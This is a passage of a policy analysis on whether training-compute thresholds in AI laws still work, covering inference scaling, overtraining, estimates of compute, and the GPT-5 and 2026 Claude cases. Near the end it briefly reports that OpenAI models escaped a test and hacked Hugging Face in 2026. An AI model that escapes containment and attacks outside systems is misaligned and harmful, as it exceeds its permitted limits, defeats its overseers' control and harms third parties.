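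Ruiloba Portilla (2026), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, has the broadest recent measurements, based on public test results for many models. The best models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

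The difference in computation may be smaller still. If model size and data were balanced in both groups, the larger models would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and need about 3.2 times as many operations per token. Using fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller models would then take only about 4.6 times as many operations.

In the same study, however, models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget, and returns to extra inference diminished in every half-year of data. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a hard scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on an easier test. On some of the hardest tasks, extra inference therefore seems to be a poor substitute for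 training.

Ruiloba Portilla did this work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and so has an interest in compute thresholds being effective. The comparison also mixes models of different ages and relies on estimated training compute for most closed models. It leaves out repeated sampling with selection, the method behind Pistillo and Villalobos's largest figures, so it can't refute those figures.

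Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one large model answer the same prompts with and without written reasoning, then trained student models of five sizes on each set of answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained to reason scored 55.4 percent, compared with 53.6 percent for a 14-billion-parameter student trained to answer directly. If both base models were pre-trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one needed about a fifth of the pre-training compute.

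The reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times longer, but each token took about a fifth as much compute, so the smaller student used one to four times as much inference compute as the larger one. That is a good trade for a developer near a threshold, but the result didn't hold generally. When Boizard and colleagues compared students at equal compute, larger models that answered directly matched or beat the reasoning models in most cases, and reasoning was competitive mainly on open-ended tasks at 7 billion parameters and above. Their training totals appear to cover only distillation and leave out the much larger pre-training run.

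The newer results suggest that, on suitable tasks, fairly little extra computation during use can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. I put much less weight on the factors of 1,000 and above, which rest on older sampling data.

### When the exchange pays

Suppose a developer wants the performance of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP but uses only 10^24 FLOP for training. It saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, worth about $69 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. If a query normally takes 10^15 FLOP and now takes 300 times that, each query uses about 3 × 10^17 more FLOP, or 21 cents' worth. After about 330 million queries, the extra computation equals the amount saved in training.

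This may be too pessimistic, because a smaller model also uses less compute per query. If model size and training data grow in proportion, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so the 10^24 model would have a tenth of the parameters. If the larger model used 10^15 FLOP for an ordinary query, the smaller one would use 10^14. Multiplying that by 300 gives only 30 times the compute the larger model uses.

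| Inference per query, compared with normal | Break-even if a normal query costs 10^15 on both models | Break-even if it costs 10^14 on the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1 billion queries | 11 billion |
| 300 times | 330 million | 3.4 billion |
| 1,000 times | 99 million | 1 billion |

A service with 10 million users who each ask ten questions a day would reach 330 million queries in just over three days and 3.4 billion in about a month. Its users would also wait longer for answers. If an ordinary answer takes ten seconds, a chain of reasoning 300 times longer takes 50 minutes, although a developer can run repeated samples in parallel. Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that shifting computation from training to use would be worthwhile for mass services.

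Shifting computation from training to use suits a developer that needs few answers and values each one highly. A research company whose staff send 50,000 hard questions a day would take 18 years to reach 330 million questions. In mathematics, a query that uses 100,000 times the normal computation takes 10^20 FLOP and costs about $70, which is little to pay for a useful proof. The shift also suits a company that is looking for flaws in one important program or using a model internally for its own research.

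As Ord points out, someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon also needs high performance on only a few tasks. That person could use a lot of computation on each question with a model that no law covers, even if the model's developer never intended this.

The law adds little incentive for such a large shift. Avoiding a compliance cost of $5 million would free up enough money for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would raise the break-even point from 330 million queries to about 355 million. A developer that trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 mostly saves money on compute, and would probably make the same choice without a threshold.

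Smaller cuts in training compute take less extra inference to offset. If Pistillo and Villalobos's general rate also holds for small changes, a developer that reduces a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 0.99 × 10^26 FLOP would need only 21 to 33 percent more inference per query to compensate. If each query normally uses 10^15 FLOP, the training compute saved would cover the extra inference for between 60 and 100 billion queries. Extra inference therefore makes it easier to stop just below the threshold, where the notch already gives developers the strongest reason to stop.

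Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. That December, a newer one needed 5 million to solve the same share. The total cost fell only about threefold because the newer model's tokens cost more.

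Ruiloba Portilla finds a median fall of 73 times a year on a different set of tests, but a weighted version of that estimate drops from 32,000 times to 27 times when one performance level is left out, so Epoch AI's range seems the safer guide. Part of the fall comes from better training and cheaper chips, which also lower the cost of training, so not all of it favours inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity, which suggests some tilt towards inference.

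### Training longer to make a model cheaper to run

A developer with many users has a reason to do the opposite and spend more compute on training. In the Chinchilla scaling law, loss falls with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so a developer can make up for a smaller model by training it on more text. The smaller model then costs less to run each time someone uses it. Researchers call this overtraining because it uses more than the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that give the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute.

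The extra training can push a model over a threshold. If parameters and text matter equally, the exponent that Pistillo and Villalobos use implies that a model half the usual size needs about 2.4 times as much text to reach the same loss, and therefore 20 percent more training compute. A developer planning a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would need 1.08 × 10^26 instead, which is enough for the American state laws to cover its model.

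In return, each answer takes half as much compute. The savings equal the extra training compute after about 2 × 10^13 tokens, or 21 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. By then, inference has used about 20 percent as much compute as the original plan allowed for training. Ord reports that inference on commercial frontier systems apparently takes more compute than training, so a popular model would pass this point.

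The text and training compute needed rise quickly as the model shrinks further. On the same assumptions, a model a quarter of the usual size needs 11 times the text and 2.8 times the training compute. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise says that developers can trade training compute against inference compute only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

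Developers have moved toward smaller models trained on more data. Google trained Gemma-7B on 6 trillion tokens, or 857 per parameter, about 43 times the usual ratio. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models have been shrinking relative to their compute-optimal size by about 42 percent a year. Scarce chips could strengthen this trend. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones.

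These trends alone don't show that training totals are rising, because a developer can also train a smaller model for longer within a fixed budget. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied that case in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, using 106 models of up to 901 million parameters. They fixed both the training compute and the inference compute per token served, so a smaller model got more attempts at every question.

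The small, overtrained models scored higher on all eight tests. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9 percent of the time with about 27 attempts, while one with 455 million succeeded 27.3 percent of the time with about two. Roberts and colleagues counted a success if any attempt was right, so the figures don't account for the difficulty of picking the right answer from the attempts. The models are also much smaller than commercial ones.

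A developer that wants to stay below a threshold can still use this finding by keeping its training compute fixed, training a smaller model on more data, and getting more out of repeated sampling. Overtraining pushes developers over the threshold when they want to serve many users at a given quality, but it also improves what they can do below it.

### What the laws and the taxonomy say about inference

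In a September 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern inference, Ansari compared the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's emerging code for frontier AI. None of the three contains any provision on inference. The comparison leaves out the American state laws, but they don't cover inference either, because their definitions include only the original training run and later modifications of the model.

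Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a covered model's risks. The gap is in the threshold that determines which models they have to assess, because it is based on training compute.

Ansari sets out twenty mechanisms that could fill it:

- Six for monitoring, such as records of how many tokens each request uses, including hidden reasoning tokens.
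- Seven for verification, such as proof from secure hardware that a particular model produced an answer.
- Seven for enforcement, such as limits on how fast a customer can send requests, licences for individual deployments, and a way to shut one down.

Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of these monitoring methods. Providers count reasoning tokens for billing, for example, so a regulator could ask for those records without waiting for new technology. Proving each computation cryptographically will take years more research, and no provider offers energy monitoring for individual requests.

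Ansari calls a mechanism "ready" if a major provider sells the underlying feature, which does not mean it would work as regulation. None of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. They are also less effective when people run open models on their own machines, because no provider keeps the records. Monitoring every request raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

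### Bringing inference into the rules

A developer knows its training compute when training ends, but inference has no comparable total. One customer may use a model for short translations while another runs it for hours on a proof. Ord suggests that a hard mathematics problem might get 1,000 times the compute of a simple one. Different parties can train a model, offer it to customers and use it. If the developer publishes the weights, it may never find out how people use them.

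This is the main practical objection to Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to convert unusually high inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a developer takes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and raises its inference compute from the normal level of about 10^11 FLOP to 10^15. They treat this increase as equivalent to multiplying training compute by 100, which brings the model to 10^26 FLOP. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and the 10^11 figure fits a single token better than a whole request.

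Even with the arithmetic corrected, a regulator would have to decide whose use counts. If the regulator counts the heaviest user's computation, one customer could bring a model under the law long after its release. The conversion rate between computation spent in use and in training also depends on the task. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be hardest for mathematics and code, where regulators might have to monitor hundreds of models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP.

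Ord suggests a trigger that a developer can check before release. The law would keep 10^26 for models in general and add a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. This avoids the need to predict what users will do, but Ord concedes that it would blur a clear rule. Training models to reason has also become common, so many developers would in effect face a threshold of 10^24.

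Regulators could instead test what a model can do with a realistic amount of inference. A test of 1,000 questions at 10,000 times the normal inference compute takes about 10^22 FLOP, or $7,000 at 2024 prices. At a million times the normal compute, it takes 10^24 FLOP, as much as training a small model from scratch, so the choice of how much to use matters a lot to a small developer. A sensible tester would keep increasing the compute until scores stopped improving. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the amount needed to reach this point has generally grown over time, so an old test can understate what a model can do now. Ord notes that Europe could use such results when it designates smaller models, a power that California lacks.

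A third approach places duties on whoever runs models at large scale. Cloud companies already meter the computation they sell, and could report it as they might report a large training run. But total inference is a poor guide to the uses that matter here. A chatbot that answers 10 billion simple questions uses about 10^25 FLOP, so it would reach a threshold on the total before someone who spends 10^20 FLOP on each of 1,000 hard questions, or 10^23 in all.

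A limit on computation per question or per customer would fit the problem better. Customers could get around it by splitting their work among several accounts, which Ansari lists as a threat, so providers would also need to know who their customers are.

When Ord first made the argument, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he warned that heavy use of inference could "derail" governance by training thresholds. In his more cautious October report, he says regulators needn't abandon the thresholds, because models with large training runs also benefit from extra inference and are still likely to be the most capable. Ruiloba Portilla's measurements support him, but they are less reassuring about a model below the threshold when its user has only a few questions and plenty of money to spend on them.

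## What developers have done

A developer's model may fall below a threshold because the developer was avoiding the law or because it had no use for a larger training run. The amount of training compute isn't enough to tell which, and companies seldom publish it, so most claims about avoidance rest on outsiders' estimates.

### How outsiders estimate training compute

If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the number of training tokens, outsiders can estimate its training compute fairly well by counting six operations per parameter per token. If they know about the hardware, they can instead multiply the number of chips by the top speed of each chip, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips sustain. Epoch AI puts utilisation at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs.

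Leaked data suggest that GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* At full speed, those chips would perform 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 95 days. At 30 to 50 percent utilisation, the total is between 1.9 × 10^25 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That whole range is above the European threshold, but the same uncertainty matters more for a model near a threshold. If a run is estimated at 10^26 FLOP by assuming 40 percent utilisation, and the true utilisation could be 30 to 50 percent, the run could have used anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

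When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that matches the unknown model's score. It uses the median across tests. To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

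| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama-3, smallest (whole family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama-3, middle (whole family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
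| Llama-3, largest (whole family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The two models that fell closest below the European threshold both had estimates above it. Seven estimates are too few to establish a pattern, but models just below a threshold matter most for detecting avoidance.

Epoch AI used these methods to compile a list of 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It found another 22 that it believed were below that level but couldn't confidently rule out. The list dates from about mid-2025 and leaves out GPT-5 and everything released in 2026, so the current number must be higher.

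Some entries depend on a single assumption. Inflection AI said that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch AI lists the model at 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier Inflection model that used that much. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, at 1.5 × 10^26 but calls this figure speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

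Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate of training compute. They include OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. Epoch AI doesn't estimate such models' training compute from their scores, because extra inference raises a score without extra training. As more developers have trained their models to reason, this method has become less useful for the models that regulators care about most.

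### What a test for bunching would need

Researchers test for bunching by sorting cases into narrow bands, fitting a smooth curve to the bands well away from the threshold, and looking for an excess just below the threshold and a shortage just above it. This takes many cases and accurate totals. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 French manufacturers, while Epoch AI's list has 25 numerical estimates, spread between 10^25 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

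Error in the estimates is a bigger obstacle to detecting the law's effect than the small number of models. Suppose 100 developers would each have trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP but cut back to 0.99 × 10^26 because of the law. Suppose also that outsiders' estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Outsiders would then place about 57 of the 100 models above 10^26 without the law and about 50 with it. Chance alone moves such a count by about five, so a researcher could easily miss the effect even though every developer had responded. With errors of about 20 percent, the count would fall from 82 to 48, which would be hard to miss.

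Epoch AI's list shows no cluster just below the American threshold. It has no estimates between 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4. Six of the 25 estimates lie just above the European threshold, between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25, a range that would have few models if developers were keeping just below the threshold. However, all these models predate the EU's duties of August 2025, and the list excludes models below 10^25. It is therefore more useful as a baseline from before the laws applied than as evidence of how developers responded to them.

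A better test would compare developers with different incentives. If many models from companies above the state laws' $500 million revenue threshold fell just under 10^26, and those from smaller companies didn't, the difference would be hard to explain by technology alone. A researcher could also compare models from before and after January 2026, when California's law began to apply.

A bunching test needs developers' own compute totals, and regulators don't collect these for models below the threshold. The European Commission receives notifications for models above its threshold, and New York and Illinois will publish lists of companies that don't include the compute used to train each model. Epoch AI compiled its list to count large models and does not test it for bunching. The published discussion of the two best-known cases, GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026, relies on other kinds of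 evidence.

### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained with about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and probably less than 10^26. Transformer points out that each earlier generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Instead, it very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier.

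The timing does not suggest that OpenAI kept GPT-5 far below the compute trend to stay under a legal threshold. No American law with a threshold at 10^26 was in force when GPT-5 came out. President Trump had revoked the Biden order in January, and Governor Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September. OpenAI could have anticipated the state laws, since New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June. But GPT-4.5 was probably under 10^26 too, so going from its 6.4 × 10^25 to GPT-5's 5 × 10^25 would not have changed a model's status under any of these laws.

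GPT-5's training compute was also about five times the European threshold, and OpenAI released the model less than a week after the EU's duties for such models began. A company designing its models around the law would have had more reason to avoid the EU's rules, because they carry much larger fines.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to the state of the technology and to competition. Reinforcement learning after pre-training had become the cheaper way to improve a model, but OpenAI could not yet apply it at the scale of GPT-4.5. Doing so would have taken more experiments, time and high-quality training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

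Epoch AI cites projections that OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Much of that compute went into experiments, which no threshold law clearly counts unless they contribute to the final model.

Transformer gives a shortage of chips as another reason for the smaller run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them. Since the run might need more than that minimum, it would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months, when OpenAI also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You called that "pretty irresponsible". Transformer's article draws heavily on Epoch AI's analysis, which partly explains why the two agree, and both infer OpenAI's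 reasons from outside the company. Still, these reasons are enough to explain the smaller run even if the law had no influence.

Other developers crossed 10^26 in this period. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26, and considers this one of its more precise estimates. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. A reliable total for GPT-6 would be better evidence of whether OpenAI is avoiding the threshold than a total for GPT-5, because California's law was in force when OpenAI released GPT-6.

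### The Claude models of 2026

The second case is harder to dismiss on dates, because SB 53 had applied since the start of 2026, and the figure came from the developer. In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute it takes to train Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many had used "considerably less". *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes part of this, as does a reply there by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware.

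According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training. This matters because the state laws count reinforcement learning.

The figure may still differ from the legal total. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes it as the compute for a single training run, but California also counts later modifications. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both likely to keep pre-training existing models between releases. If McCandlish counted only the new training for such a model, its legal total would be higher, possibly above 10^26.

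McCandlish said "most", so some of the 2026 models probably did pass the threshold. Outsiders can only guess which:

- Nesov names the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, and thinks Opus 5.5 is probably another. He suggests about 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0.
- A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* says that Mythos is plausibly large enough to have used 10^27.
- Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests a model about five times larger.

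These guesses could be well off. Nesov earlier put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 but now thinks that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, which would make his earlier estimate at least three times too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for the first Opus 4 may also be too high, though McCandlish's statement doesn't cover 2025.

If the Fable models are above the threshold, Anthropic already has the duties of a large frontier developer and gains little by keeping its other models below the threshold. Avoidance also doesn't explain well why the totals are "considerably" below 10^26, because a developer that wanted to escape the duties could have stopped at 0.99 × 10^26 and had a better model.

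Anthropic's models were also trained with less than 10^26 FLOP before any state had a law with that threshold. According to a writer's note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25. A model could use two and a half times as much compute as either and still be under the American threshold.

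None of this rules out avoidance. Anthropic knows where the threshold is and has not said how large its training runs would have been without it. A statement about most models would not reveal a plan to keep one particular model just under the threshold. The statement does show that leading models can be below 10^26, whatever the reason.

### Better algorithms, cheaper service and scarce chips

Anthropic's own explanation is that its algorithms have improved. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pre-training loss at about the same time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues there that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it didn't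 limit its pace of research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months, which means it falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, finds a rate that is higher but broadly consistent with earlier work.

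Other estimates are much further apart. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a gain of 16 to 60 times a year, based on how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute. A commenter objects that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Inefficient models are easy to catch up with, so a rate based on them exaggerates progress among the best models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* criticises three well-known lower estimates, which give halving times of six to eight months. It argues that they measure different things and that the two about training are misleading.

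A yearly improvement in training methods of 1.8 to 5.3 times is enough to make McCandlish's statement plausible. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in each of two consecutive years gets a second model as good as one that would have needed between 1.6 × 10^26 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the first year's methods. Epoch AI reports that the compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. At the top of the range, the developer could roughly keep up with a competitor that only added compute at that pace. At the bottom, it would fall behind by a factor of almost three each year.

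Efficiency explains how a model trained with less than 10^26 operations can be so good, but not why a company with plenty of chips would stop there. The company could also have trained a larger model, and its competitors are improving their methods too.

Developers have favored post-training over larger pre-training runs partly because it was a better use of the money, as with GPT-5. In Anthropic's published charts, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a pre-training loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the company's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the same index, compared with 149 for o3, which gained more from reinforcement learning than GPT-4.5 did from a larger pre-training run.

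Developers also have a reason to build smaller models because they cost less to serve. If Mythos is five times larger than Anthropic's other leading models, it takes about five times as much compute per token. A model a fifth of the size, trained on the same text, also takes a fifth of the training compute, or 6 × 10^25 using Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 for the largest models. A company that sells one expensive model and several cheaper ones could therefore easily have most of its models under 10^26 without considering the law. Smaller models, together with better methods, seem to me the most natural explanation of McCandlish's statement, though this depends on guesses about model size.

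The shortage of chips is a weaker explanation for 2026 than for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 3 million of the world's 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s complete 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so a company with a million chips could do this with a tenth of them. Scarcity makes a large run more expensive, because the same chips could be earning money from customers, but it no longer prevents a run of this size.

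Anthropic also seems to plan to go well past the threshold. In late November 2026 it announced that it would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nesov guesses that this run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Anthropic's support for a lower threshold

According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. This would cover most of the models that McCandlish described, unless "considerably less" meant less than a tenth of 10^26. A company that kept its models under 10^26 to escape regulation would have little reason to ask for a lower threshold or to announce that its models were below the existing one.

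A lower American threshold may add only some paperwork for Anthropic, though. Its models above 10^25 already have to meet the EU's rules if it sells them there, and it already has staff and procedures for testing them. A competitor that had never been covered would need a whole compliance programme. So the proposal is only moderate evidence against deliberate avoidance.

Critics have been more suspicious of Anthropic's motives, mostly because of a draft federal bill that leaked in October 2026. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the technology investor David Sacks objected to the bill's 10^25 FLOP threshold and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A company's revenue matters here as well as its compute, but training gets cheaper every year, so more firms will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP.

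Safety advocates made the opposite complaint, that the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before the House. He argues that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now, and that it reads as if Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. On this view, covering more models achieves little if the duties are light.

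Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and left out some of what Anthropic would like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded and thought the draft was a bad sign even as an opening offer. Hashim and Mowshowitz object to the bill as a whole. Their criticism gives reason to doubt that Anthropic wants strict regulation, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic sized its models to fit under 10^26.

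### What California learns about a model below 10^26

California's rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting don't cover a leading model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around these three subjects. The developer can also leave the model out of its confidential summaries about internal use.

For a company like Anthropic, the gap is partial as long as it also has a model above the threshold. The state still gets the company's framework, and the company has to explain how it manages the risks of its largest models. If Kaplan is right that a developer could stay at the frontier with no run above 10^26, a company that did so would not count as a frontier developer under SB 53. It would have no obligations to the state under the act, and its employees would lose the act's protection for reporting dangers.

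That would be an odd result for a law that its sponsor presented, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. Singer and colleagues still list which companies the policy should apply to among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

Anthropic publishes a good deal about its work anyway. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees AI agents on its own systems, and how it divides up its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have. Kaplan's article included scores from an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and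 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Some of this goes beyond what SB 53 requires, and it covers Anthropic's smaller models too.

Anthropic, however, decides what to publish and can stop publishing. No state can fine it for leaving something out, and another developer with an equally capable model below the threshold could choose to publish nothing.

Crossing the compute threshold doesn't guarantee disclosure. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Reporting depends on the kind of incident as well as the kind of model, so California's statement doesn't show that the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked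 California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

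## Forecasts of how many models would be covered

Outsiders can seldom tell why one model fell below a threshold, but the number of models above it might show whether developers are responding to the law. A number lower than a forecaster had predicted for a world without threshold laws could be a sign of avoidance. Two forecasts from spring 2025 come close to providing that baseline. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) makes projections up to 2028, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published five weeks later, extends to 2030. Both were written to tell regulators how many models to expect, not to detect avoidance.

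### From total computing power to a number of models

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute used for AI worldwide and assume that it grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This rate is a weighted average of two figures. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, total training compute grew by a factor of 6.3 a year between 2017 and 2023. Romeo Dean's forecast for the AI 2027 scenario has a factor of 3.4, which assumes that the stock of suitable computing power grows by a factor of 2.25 a year and the share of it used for AI by a factor of 1.5. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight as Epoch AI's, which they call a subjective choice.

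They then assume that 40 percent of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, answering users and other work.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each order of magnitude in model size received roughly ten times as much compute as the one below it. Under that pattern, models within one order of magnitude of the year's largest run get 90 percent of the training compute, the next order of magnitude gets 9 percent, and so on. The largest run gets between 5 and 50 percent. A program then draws models at random in each size range until the compute for that range runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

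If models ten times as large get ten times as much compute in total, every order of magnitude contains the same number of models. That number depends on the largest run's share of the year's compute. If the share is 16 percent, which is near the middle of the assumed range on a logarithmic scale, and models are spread evenly on that scale, the average model in the top order of magnitude uses about 39 percent as much compute as the largest, or 6 percent of the year's total. The top order of magnitude gets 90 percent of the total, which is enough for about 15 models.

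The largest training run grows 4.1 times a year, or 0.6 of an order of magnitude, so each year should bring about nine more new models above a fixed threshold than the year before. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The total therefore grows by more models each year but more slowly than exponentially, almost doubling in 2025 and rising by only 41 percent in 2028.

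### From the largest training run downwards

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run instead. Three of its six inputs determine the size of that run: how much a developer invests in the hardware, how much arithmetic the hardware delivers per dollar, and how long the run lasts. The other three determine how many models exceed a threshold: the number of notable models released each year, the number that use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and the past distribution of model sizes.

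Epoch AI varied three of these inputs to create three scenarios.

| Scenario | Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | Notable models released in 2030 | Models above a tenth of the largest run in 2030 | Total above 10^26 by start of 2027 | Total above 10^26 by start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
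| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

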